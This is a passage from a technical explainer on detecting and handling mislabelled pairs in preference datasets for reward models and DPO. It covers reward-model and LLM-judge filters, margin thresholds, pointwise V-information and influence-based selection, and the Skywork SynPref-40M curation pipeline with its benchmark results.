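The team then tried three treatments. Flipping the labels of the lowest two tenths and retraining on them improved validation accuracy. The other two treatments change the loss:

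$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(m-\hat\mu)$$

Label smoothing treats each label as having a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the reward gap between the two responses is about 2.2, and widening the gap further raises the loss. Smoothing helped most on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where training loss had quickly fallen to zero while validation loss rose. The adaptive margin $\hat\mu$ trains the model to put a larger reward gap between the responses in clear pairs, as Meta's margin based on annotators' ratings did for Llama 2. It also reduces the influence of suspect labels. For a pair with $\hat\mu = -2$ and a current reward gap of 0, the gradient weight drops from 0.50 to 0.12.

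On the full dataset, the ordinary reward model and the one with only an adaptive margin scored highest on the original validation labels, but their scores peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined. The versions that flipped or smoothed suspect labels scored lower on those labels but were steadier on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. The original validation labels contain the same noise as the training data, so a filter can lower accuracy on them and still improve the model. In reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, the policies trained against the corrected reward models moved steadily away from their starting point, while the others moved abruptly late in training. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly less harmful than the baseline, with a smaller gain in helpfulness.

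One weakness is that the ensemble scored its own training data, whereas Gao and colleagues used held-out pairs to avoid memorised labels. The method also requires ten training runs and then twenty scorings per pair. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, includes an eight-model version that treats a fixed percentage of pairs, those with the lowest average margins, as mislabelled. This will flag correct labels if the dataset is clean and miss wrong ones if it is dirty. The benchmark also includes a committee of public reward models that vote on each label, which needs no training, but the models may have been trained on the same data. The Skywork pipeline used two reward models in its filter.

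### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads the prompt and the responses and gives its verdict in text. It can work through a calculation or trace a program before deciding, which an ordinary reward model cannot do. *Clean First, Align Later* uses GPT-4o to score the two responses and counts the label as wrong when the rejected response scores higher. Scoring responses one at a time produces many ties. For example, GPT-4 often gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same score.

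Asking directly which response is better avoids most ties but introduces position bias, a tendency to prefer whichever response comes first or second. Many datasets store the chosen response first. If the prompt keeps that order, a judge that favours the first response will endorse nearly every label, and the screen can fail without anyone noticing. Randomising the order turns the bias into noise. Asking twice with the order swapped exposes it, because a real preference between the responses wouldn't change with the order. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), which builds reward models for tasks that include images, has several models judge each pair in both orders. It labels the pair by majority vote and discards it if the vote is tied.

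Repeated votes help only with errors that vary from vote to vote. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. But a judge that is biased toward long answers will have that bias in all five votes, and the result will look unanimous. Votes from different model families are more useful than repeated votes from one. For the same reason, a GPT-4o judge is a poor check on a dataset that GPT-4 labelled.

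Judges typically need more compute than reward models. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each response has 400. A reward model with 8 billion parameters processes 1,200 tokens per pair. A judge with 70 billion parameters that compares the responses in both orders, writing 200 tokens each time, processes 2,400 tokens and does about 17 times as much arithmetic. One way to save compute is to score every pair with a reward model and send only the doubtful ones to a judge. The judge should also check a random sample of the remaining pairs, because some will have wrong labels that the reward model confidently agrees with.

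### Margin thresholds

A consistency filter sets the minimum margin at zero, but developers often set it higher to remove near-ties as well. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another model's internal activity into words, keeps a pair only if the chosen response scores more than 0.2 above the rejected one. Its rewards build on measures such as F1, which range from 0 to 1, so 0.2 is a sizeable gap. Scores from the Skywork model that Xiao and colleagues used spread much more widely, so the same cutoff would remove almost nothing beyond the pairs that a zero cutoff already removes. Percentile cutoffs don't depend on the scale of the scores. *P²-DPO* (2026) generated 5,733 pairs and kept those in the central 95% of margins under the reference model.

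Any threshold depends on which model supplies the margin. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared an external margin, taken from a public Skywork reward model, with an implicit one. The implicit margin came from comparing a 3-billion-parameter model before and after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs from the pool, so it reflects what the model learned from the pool. The two margins correlated only weakly, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one.

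To combine them, the team converts each margin $m_i$ into a probability $p_i$ by clipping it to a range from $L$ to $U$ and rescaling, then multiplies the evidence:

$$p_i = \frac{\text{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

The pairs with the highest $P$ form the training set. Two sources at 0.7 give $P = 0.84$, and one at 0.7 with another at 0.3 gives $P = 0.5$. The formula assumes that the sources err independently once the true preference is fixed, so it overcounts the evidence from two reward models that share a bias. The method is also supposed to demote any pair with a low score from one source, but a margin at or above $U$ gives $p_i = 1$, which makes $P = 1$ unless the other source is at zero.

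The table gives the win rates (in percent, with GPT-4 as judge) of DPO policies trained on 2,000 pairs picked in different ways. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HH stands for HH-RLHF.

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Most negative external margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
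| Highest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Strongly negative margins, whether implicit or external, identified harmful pairs, but high margins were a less reliable sign of good ones. The pairs with the highest implicit margins were worse than random pairs on TL;DR, and those with the highest external margins were slightly worse than random on HH. Combining the two margins worked well on all three datasets. These results are for DPO policies, and a reward model might respond differently to such a narrow selection.

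Filters can also use the change in a pair's margin during training, as *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) does. It scores each pair with a base model and again with a copy trained on the whole dataset. It drops pairs whose margins start negative and fall further, because even training directly on the label failed to move the model towards it. It then removes some of the pairs whose margins remain small. The printed formula for this second step does the opposite, giving pairs with small margins a higher chance of staying, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. Together with two changes to the training procedure, the filter raised length-corrected win rates by an average of 3.4% over existing methods.

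### Pointwise V-information

A pair may be of little use because the model can't learn anything from it. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, measured this with V-information, the amount of information about an output that a given family of models can extract from an input. "V" stands for the family. The score for one example is its pointwise V-information (PVI). To obtain it, they fine-tune one model $g'$ with the input $x$ and another model $g$ without it, and compare the probabilities the two give to the correct output $y$:

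$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

Let $x$ be a prompt with two responses in random order and $y$ the label. A model that can't see the text gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the model that sees the text, $g'$, gives the recorded label 0.8, the score is 0.68 bits. If it gives 0.3, the score is −0.74 bits, so reading the text made the label harder to predict. If $g'$ is a Bradley-Terry reward model, the score equals $1 + \log_2\sigma(m)$, which is positive exactly when the margin $m$ is positive. Dropping pairs that score below zero is then equivalent to applying the consistency filter.

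In a second version, $y$ is the text of the preferred response, and the score measures how much the prompt helps predict it. This version ignores the rejected response, so it can't detect a swapped label directly.

Scoring takes little compute because the scoring model can be much smaller than the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues scored pairs with T5-base, a small model from 2019, and trained a 7-billion-parameter DPO policy on the pairs they kept. On the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, dropping pairs with negative scores left 35,000 of 43,000. The policy then gave the chosen response the higher probability on 64.6% of test pairs, up from 60.4% without filtering and compared with 60.7% after removing the same number of pairs at random. On UltraFeedback, the filter removed almost half the pairs. Accuracy on the same measure rose from 55.1% to 55.5%, but the accuracy of the implicit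 reward fell from 72.4% to 71.0%. Many good UltraFeedback pairs may be unlearnable for a small model but useful for training a larger one.

The same framework can test a single feature of the text. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit votes, the full text carried 0.117 bits about the label, and the difference in length alone carried 0.066. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. After filtering, the policy's average answer shrank from 109 words to 57, with almost no loss of accuracy. An agreement filter wouldn't have made this correction if its own model was also biased toward longer responses.

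### Influence on the model being trained

The methods so far mostly treat quality as a property of the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it also depends on the model in training. They start from the influence function, which estimates how validation performance would change if one pair were missing. In simplified form it is a dot product of two gradients:

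$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the loss on training pair $d$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation set and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. When the gradients point the same way, a training step on the pair also lowers validation loss.

The team divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The lowest third raised the loss on separate test pairs. The highest third lowered that loss at first and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing, which suggests that the model was enlarging a few margins at the expense of the rest. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose influence falls between two cut-offs.

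Computing exact influence requires a gradient for every pair. For a model with 1 billion parameters, 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on an H100 graphics processor, six for the pairs themselves and the rest for the validation set. At six hours per 5,000 pairs, 40 million pairs would take over five years. The team's substitute needs only forward passes. It combines the implicit reward margin with the difference in loss between the current model and a copy trained on the validation set, and keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both. This took five minutes for the same 5,000 pairs, or about four weeks for 40 million, not counting the time to train the extra models. Between 70% and 78% of its choices matched those of exact influence.

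With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the DPO policy trained on the selected 64% of UltraFeedback beat the starting model in 84.0% of comparisons. The win rate was 77.6% with the full training set, 82.7% with a selection made by a reward model and 64.3% with the pairs the method dropped. Selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, so a dataset filtered for one model may suit another less well. The validation pairs also came from UltraFeedback, so the "good" direction was whatever GPT-4's ratings favoured. The team tested only DPO and one similar method. The gradient formula would also work with a reward model's loss, but these results don't show whether the middle third would still be best.

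### UltraMix and the 20 to 30% of contradicted labels

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied several of these signals to five open datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt's topic, difficulty and quality, and FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored both responses. In the first four datasets, which are widely used and well regarded, FsfairX scored the rejected response higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. This happened less often in the coding dataset, probably because many of its rejected programs contain deliberately inserted bugs.

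When FsfairX contradicts a label, either could be wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with errors independent of the labeling errors. Of every 100 pairs, it will contradict the labels on 26, which is within the range the study found. The label is wrong in only 8 of those, and the reward model is wrong in the other 18. Dropping all 26 reduces label noise from 10% to under 3% but also discards a fifth of the correct labels, disproportionately from hard pairs, where reward models err most. Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, which also supplies part of TuluDPO. They compared it with a Skywork reward model on two of the datasets and found similar distributions of margins, but two models can produce similar distributions and still contradict the labels on different pairs.

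Dropping the contradicted pairs nevertheless raised the DPO policy's average over 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for each of the five datasets and two starting models. The full recipe, which produced the UltraMix dataset, also required good prompts and fairly high scores for the chosen responses, removed duplicates, and then added back mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs that the first pass had cut. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and raised the average from TuluDPO's 54.0 to 56.0 with Llama and from 59.6 to 62.1 with Qwen. With Llama, the agreement filter alone gave 51.7 on the merged pool and the recipe without it gave 52.9. Both are below unfiltered TuluDPO, so the gain came from combining the filter with the other steps.

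The study also compared its approach with filtering by reward gap, which keeps only the pairs with the largest margins. The main comparison is hard to trust because its scores for gap filtering plus a prompt-quality filter exactly match those the paper gives elsewhere for an early version of UltraMix, on all 14 benchmarks and for both models. A second comparison, on HelpSteer3, doesn't have this problem. The table shows average scores on two groups of benchmarks, versions 1 and 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

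| HelpSteer3 pairs used | Llama, first | Llama, second | Qwen, first | Qwen, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.46 | 39.21 | 65.74 | 47.44 |
| Chosen response scores higher | 63.98 | 39.61 | 66.02 | 47.73 |
| Gap in the top 40% | 63.22 | 37.70 | 65.42 | 46.59 |

Checking the order helped slightly, but filtering by gap hurt performance. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the direction of a margin is more informative than its size. However, their gap filter kept only 40% of the pairs, so part of the drop in performance may come from having less data. The result also seems to conflict with the success of high-margin selection in *Less is More*, though that paper measured chat win rates instead of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

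### Five pairs through three filters

The five invented pairs below show how the first three methods can disagree.

1. A rater clicked the wrong button, so the label favours a reply that ignores the question.
2. The label correctly favours a short program over a longer, well-commented one with a subtle bug.
3. Two replies discuss whether gold or silver makes the better gift, and careful readers would split evenly.
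4. The dataset is meant to reward one-sentence summaries, and the label correctly favours one over a fuller summary.
5. A rater preferred a detailed history answer with a false date to a brief correct one.

The first filter keeps a pair if the mean margin of three public reward models is positive. The second uses two LLM judges, each shown the pair in both orders, and keeps the pair if at least three of the four votes match the label. The third uses the combined probability from *Less is More*, with limits of −4 and 4, and keeps pairs above 0.6. Its external margin comes from one of the three reward models.

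| Pair | Mean margin | Votes for the label | External, implicit margin | Combined probability | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misclick | −2.1 | 0 of 4 | −2.4, −0.8 | 0.14 | None |
| 2. Subtle bug | −0.6 | 3 of 4 | −0.8, 0.0 | 0.40 | Judges |
| 3. Gold or silver | 0.9 | 2 of 4 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.50 | Reward models |
| 4. Short summary | −1.0 | 1 of 4 | −0.8, 2.4 | 0.73 | Combined score |
| 5. False date | 1.4 | 3 of 4 | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.78 | All three |

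All three filters catch the misclick. The judges keep the program pair because they can trace the code, while the reward models respond to the comments. On the gift question, each judge picks whichever reply comes first, so the votes cancel out, but the reward models score the longer reply higher and keep the pair. Only the implicit margin reflects the rule about short summaries, because it comes from the only model trained on the pool. The judges would probably have kept that pair too if they had been told the rule. The false date gets through all three filters because the rater, the reward models and the judges all favor detailed replies. Requiring all three filters to agree would keep only this pair, whose label is wrong.

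### What to do with a flagged pair

A developer can drop a flagged pair, flip its label, relabel it or give it less weight. The best choice depends mainly on the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

Dropping is the usual default. It can't add a wrong label, but it removes every correct label that the filter flagged by mistake.

Flipping a flagged label keeps the pair, but flipping them all helps only if most of them are wrong. In the example with 26% contradictions, 31% of the flagged labels were wrong, so flipping them all would leave 69% wrong. But in the lowest group of Wang and colleagues' validation set, flipping would have raised agreement with GPT-4 from 16% to 84%. This may explain why flipping worked for their lowest fifth but not for the larger block that Gao and colleagues flipped. *DT2IT-MRM* flips more cautiously, changing only the lower half of the pairs with negative preference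 strength and then dropping any pair that still contradicts its own reward model. Flipping does not help with ambiguous pairs, because neither label is right.

Relabelling a pair means having a better judge, either a person or a stronger model, label it again. It is the only action that adds new information, and it is the most expensive. Pairs on which the methods disagree, such as the program and the short summary, are good candidates. The relabelling form should allow ties.

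Down-weighting keeps the label but limits its effect. Label smoothing does less of this than its name suggests. At a margin of −3, smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the gradient weight only from 0.95 to 0.85. Forward correction instead builds the error rate $\varepsilon$ into the predicted probability of seeing the label:

$$L = -\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\right]$$

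With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight at a margin of −3 falls to 0.26, because the formula treats a strongly contradicted label as a likely mistake. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested this correction on three datasets after flipping some of their labels. The reward models scored single responses, and the share of variation they explained rose from 0.087 to 0.116 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.409 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

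People make more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others, so assuming a single error rate is crude. *CleanRM* (2026), which covers ratings of single responses, lets the rate vary by example. Where the error rate exceeds one half, the wrong label dominates the gradient and the model learns the error. The method needs a small set of clean labels to estimate these rates, because noisy labels alone are generally not enough.

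## A full pipeline: SynPref-40M and Skywork-Reward-V2

The Skywork project combined most of these screening methods in one pipeline. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI described SynPref-40M, a pool of 40 million preference pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million of them. ICLR 2026 lists the paper under a different title, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

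The pipeline has two stages. In Stage 1, people carefully label a small set of pairs, and language models use those labels as examples to label more, bringing the total to about a million. In Stage 2, reward models trained on these labeled pairs screen the remaining tens of millions without further human help.

### The pool

All the pairs came from public datasets on Hugging Face, drawn from more than 40 sources. Language models wrote the prompts, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs. More than 95% are in English, and information-seeking questions and coding tasks make up 73%. The team first tried generating new responses to the collected prompts, but this cost too much at scale, so the pipeline used responses and labels that others had published.

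Before each round, the team removed duplicates and any pair that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt. They later ran a stricter search, comparing sequences of 5 to 13 words across the prompts and both responses, and found no further contamination. Pairs with original human labels went to Stage 1, and the rest to Stage 2.

### Stage 1: careful labels and the model's mistakes

The team started with the second version of a set of 80,000 pairs that it had used for its previous reward models. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), this version leaves out 4,957 pairs from the first that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

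Language models then described each pair with five attributes: the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, the qualities the user wants, and a guideline for judging that pair. For the question about gold and silver necklaces, the guideline might be to favour a response that asks about the recipient. People checked the attributes of 500 pairs and agreed with the task type in 96.2% of cases, the level of controversy in 90.6% and the objectivity in 87.4%. They rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

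Annotators used the attributes to decide which response was better. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide. They started with objective, uncontroversial pairs, which affects what cases the final dataset contains. To save them time, a language model had already marked the responses in many objective pairs as correct or incorrect.

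Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, did this work. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The paper also gives the number of fully checked pairs as "fewer than 500K", which is consistent with that total but much less precise.

Gold labels are those that people checked, and silver labels are those from language models. Once it had both, the team ran eight rounds of the same three steps.

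**Training.** The team trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver pairs, keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the gold pairs, and calls it the "best reward model".

**Retrieval.** The model scores every gold pair. The team then searches the unchecked pool for pairs with similar prompts and attributes, and takes more of them when the model did badly. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct response in a gold pair, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

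$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| $p$ | Margin | Calculation | Pairs retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.41 | Wrong, so the maximum applies | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, rounded up | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, rounded up | 1 |

The number of retrieved pairs drops from 8 to 4 when $p$ passes 0.5. With the scores from the Schrödinger's cat example, the pipeline would retrieve four pairs for the comparison with a margin of 0.01 and eight for the one with a margin of −0.18, though the model is almost equally uncertain about both. Because of the rounding, the pipeline retrieves one pair even for a gold pair that the model ranks correctly with near certainty. If the model gets 20 of every 100 gold pairs wrong and gives the correct response a probability of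 at least 0.875 in the other 80, the pipeline will retrieve 160 pairs that resemble the model's errors and 80 that resemble its successes.

The self-training method described earlier does the reverse, adding only pairs the model is already confident about. Retrieving by error brings in more hard pairs but also more ambiguous ones, because a model will often get the "wrong" answer on a gold pair that has no clear answer. It is therefore important that annotators can discard such pairs.

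Labelling each retrieved pair starts with a second search, which finds similar gold pairs. Up to eight of these go into a prompt as worked examples, along with their attributes and the annotation guidelines. Several language models then judge the retrieved pair, with its two responses shown in random order. Each model answers several times, and the team combines the answers first within each model and then across models. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and stronger models that could search the web joined them in the final stage.

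To see how much the examples helped, the team relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured agreement with the existing gold labels.

| Labeller | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |

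Unaided people score low partly because of how the test was labeled. The gold labels came from people who used search engines and language models, so a method that also uses those tools is likely to make similar choices. Still, most annotators aren't experts in mathematics or programming, and a model that can run code has a real advantage on those questions.

The pipeline uses the gold set to pick the checkpoint, choose which pairs to retrieve and supply the examples for the judges. Accuracy on the gold set therefore stops being an independent measure of progress after the first round. The team checked each round on a separate human-labelled set, and the results didn't affect the pipeline.

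### Stage 2: two reward models and a group of judges

Stage 2 begins with the best reward model from Stage 1. If it gives the labelled winner a probability above 0.5, the pair needs no new label. This only means that the labelled winner scored higher than the other response, by any amount, so a margin of 0.01 passes with a probability of 0.5025. The paper describes the test as the model's confidence exceeding 0.5, which makes it sound stricter than it is. The self-training method's threshold of 0.8 was much stricter.

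When the best reward model disagrees with the label, the language models judge the pair as they did in Stage 1, with similar gold pairs as examples. This limits the compute-intensive judging to these pairs, but wrong labels go unchecked when the reward model agrees with them.

As another check, the team trained a second reward model, the gold reward model, on gold labels only. The rule in the main text keeps a pair only if its label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the best model or the language models.

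| Gold model | Best model | Language models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Not needed | Keep |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Agree | Keep |
| Agrees | Disagrees | Disagree | Discard |
| Disagrees | Either | Either | Discard |

A hard pair with a correct label is therefore lost if the gold model misjudges it, even when every other judge agrees with the label. An appendix instead says that the filter keeps pairs when both reward models agree with the label and flips pairs where there is disagreement. The two versions treat the second row of the table differently, so anyone rebuilding the pipeline will have to choose between them. About 5 million pairs passed the consistency check without needing attributes or new labels.

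The two reward models are not independent. The best model was trained on silver labels from judges shown gold examples, and its checkpoint was selected using the gold labels. An unusual preference among the annotators could therefore influence both models. A later human check of kept and flipped pairs gives some idea of how well the filter worked.

The final dataset keeps 26 million of the 40 million pairs (65%). The team also flipped the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and used all 40 million to train an experimental model. The project's README recommends this model only for research and other non-production uses.

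### Curated and uncurated data

In a test using an early version of the pool with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs in Stage 2 did not improve on the initial model, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score. WorldPM also found that extra data did little to improve results on tests of subjective preference, but its larger models did improve on objective tests. The results may differ because WorldPM's labels were votes from one carefully chosen group of forums, while the Skywork pool mixed labels from dozens of sources.

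In a separate experiment, the team trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9% over seven benchmarks. The best single dataset, a mixture made for the small language model OLMo 2 1B, gave 69.4%. The other datasets gave averages between 44.8% and 69.0%, with the lowest from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF.

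The half-point gap between the combined set and the best single one is too small to show that combining datasets does harm. In another experiment, reward models trained on three similar subsets of the uncurated data differed by up to 0.6 points. Still, merging all the datasets brought no benefit, even though it provided much more data.

The averages also don't show how closely a dataset resembles a particular test. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged only 61.7%, but it had the highest score, 69.4%, on PPE's human votes, which came from the same website. A developer who judged datasets by one benchmark would partly be selecting for similarity to that benchmark.

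### The value of human work

The team compared ways of curating data within the first round of Stage 1, because repeating all eight rounds for each method would have taken too long. It started with a reward model trained on the seed pairs, then added a random sample of the unchecked pool, curated in different ways. Curation by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Giving the language models retrieved gold examples added 0.9 points over plain language-model labelling, which provided part of the benefit of human curation at a much lower cost.

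A second experiment tested what the human annotators needed. The same people labelled three similar subsets, each under different conditions. The seed model scored 71.0.

| Annotators' resources | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the five attributes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

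The scores of these three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Most of the benefit appeared when the annotators could look things up. Many human preference datasets are made by paying people to read two answers and pick one, which may therefore add little to a pool like this one.

The longest comparison covers all eight rounds of Stage 1. The human-guided recipe uses gold labels and gold examples. The unguided version filters the same pairs from each round using only the best reward model and the language models, which are given no gold examples. The table shows average scores for some of the rounds.

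| Round | No curation | Guided, kept pairs | Guided, with flipped pairs | Unguided, kept pairs | Unguided, with flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By the eighth round, the guided recipe with flipped pairs had reached 83.0, while the unguided versions were between 74 and 75, a level the guided recipe had passed in its first round. Because both versions worked on the same pairs, the gap measures how human guidance affects the labels, but not how it affects which pairs are collected. The team didn't have the time or money to run Stage 2 without human guidance, so nobody knows whether tens of millions of extra pairs would have narrowed the gap. The unguided judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might need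 less guidance.

### Why flipping worked only with guidance

Adding flipped pairs raised the score at every stage of the guided recipe, by 2 to 5.2 points. In the unguided recipe, it lowered the score in seven of nine comparisons and never raised it by more than 0.3 points.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that 20 of every 100 labels are wrong and that we flip every label a filter flags. A filter that judges 80% of pairs correctly would flag 16 of the 20 wrong labels and 16 of the 80 right ones, for no net gain. A filter that is right 90% of the time would flag 18 wrong labels and 8 right ones, so flipping would improve the data. At 75%, the agreement rate of unaided language models on objective gold pairs, it would flag 15 wrong labels and 20 right ones, so flipping would make the data worse. The 20% error rate is an assumption, but the pattern fits the results.

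If flipping 14 million labels improved the final model by correcting them, then more than half of those labels were probably wrong. The pool would then have contained at least 7 million wrong labels, or more than one in six. The team didn't check the discarded pairs thoroughly enough to confirm this, and it warns that many may have been good. Some would also be ambiguous.

### How much data the models needed

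After training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of the early 16-million-pair set, a preliminary version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on average across six benchmarks than the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The average excludes RewardBench 2, which had not yet come out.

The 290,000 pairs are the data the model had seen partway through a longer training run, not a separate dataset selected for quality. They had already gone through the pipeline, including months of annotation. The result shows that a model needs few curated pairs to reach this level, but not that curating 290,000 pairs from scratch would be easy. The paper also draws budgeting advice from this result, which bears on how much data to discard.

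Stage 1 seems to account for much of the improvement. The guided recipe with flipped pairs reached 83.0 using about a million pairs, and the final model trained on all 40 million averaged 88.6. The two figures come from different versions of the data and possibly different benchmarks, so the gap of about six points is only a rough estimate of what Stage 2 added.

### Results at release

The team released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and start from public Llama or Qwen models, so the improvement over earlier reward models didn't come from a new training objective. The table compares five of them with the earlier leader and two sets of language-model judges. Scores are percentages, and the last five columns are Skywork models, each named after the model it started from.

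| Benchmark | INF-ORM 70B (earlier leader) | GPT-4o as a judge | All the pipeline's judges together | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, all 40 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 86.7 | 93.9 | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 64.9 | 83.2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
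| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 67.1 | 89.6 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 73.8 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 59.8 | 87.8 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 70.4 | 86.0 | 70.9 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the earlier leader, which is about forty times its size. The larger Llama model roughly matched the combined judges that had labelled much of its data, and it costs far less to run. The judges were still better at checking correctness, as the rows for PPE correctness and JudgeBench show. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, also scored higher than every Skywork model on JudgeBench, at 86.2%.

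The starting model also made a large difference. Both 8-billion-parameter models in the 26-million-pair group trained on the same data, but the one based on Llama scored 6.5 points higher on average than the one based on Qwen3. That is twice the gain from the full human annotation protocol in the first-round experiment. A developer comparing datasets therefore needs to use the same starting model for each.

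The 79.8% on PPE's human votes is surprisingly high, because individual votes are noisy and the combined judges reached only 75.7%. The model may have learned what Chatbot Arena users tend to like. Removing shared prompts from the training data prevents it from memorising the test, but leaves in other votes by the same kind of user.

The reward models also worked well for reinforcement learning. The team trained policies on difficult prompts from its own pool and averaged their scores on four chat benchmarks. Supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 33.2. Reinforcement learning with the team's previous 27-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 34.4, and the new Llama reward model raised it to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's official chat version. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores in the same order were 40.0, 49.0, 52.3 and 51.2. The setup favoured the new reward models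 because the prompts came from the pool used to build their training data, and Malik and colleagues had found that policies do worse when the reward model has trained on different prompts.

The project's README file links to the eight models but not to a copy of SynPref-40M. When the paper appeared, readers asked for the dataset in the comments on the paper's Hugging Face page. Without the dataset, other researchers can test the models but can't examine which pairs the filter removed.

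### The models in late 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2 was still among the strongest conventional reward models in comparisons published in 2026. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) ranked the 40-million-pair model first on RM-Bench, using its original score of 96.0%. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026), a Skywork reward model had the highest average across three general benchmarks, at 90.3%. The paper's own method, which scores responses against written criteria, averaged 87.2%.

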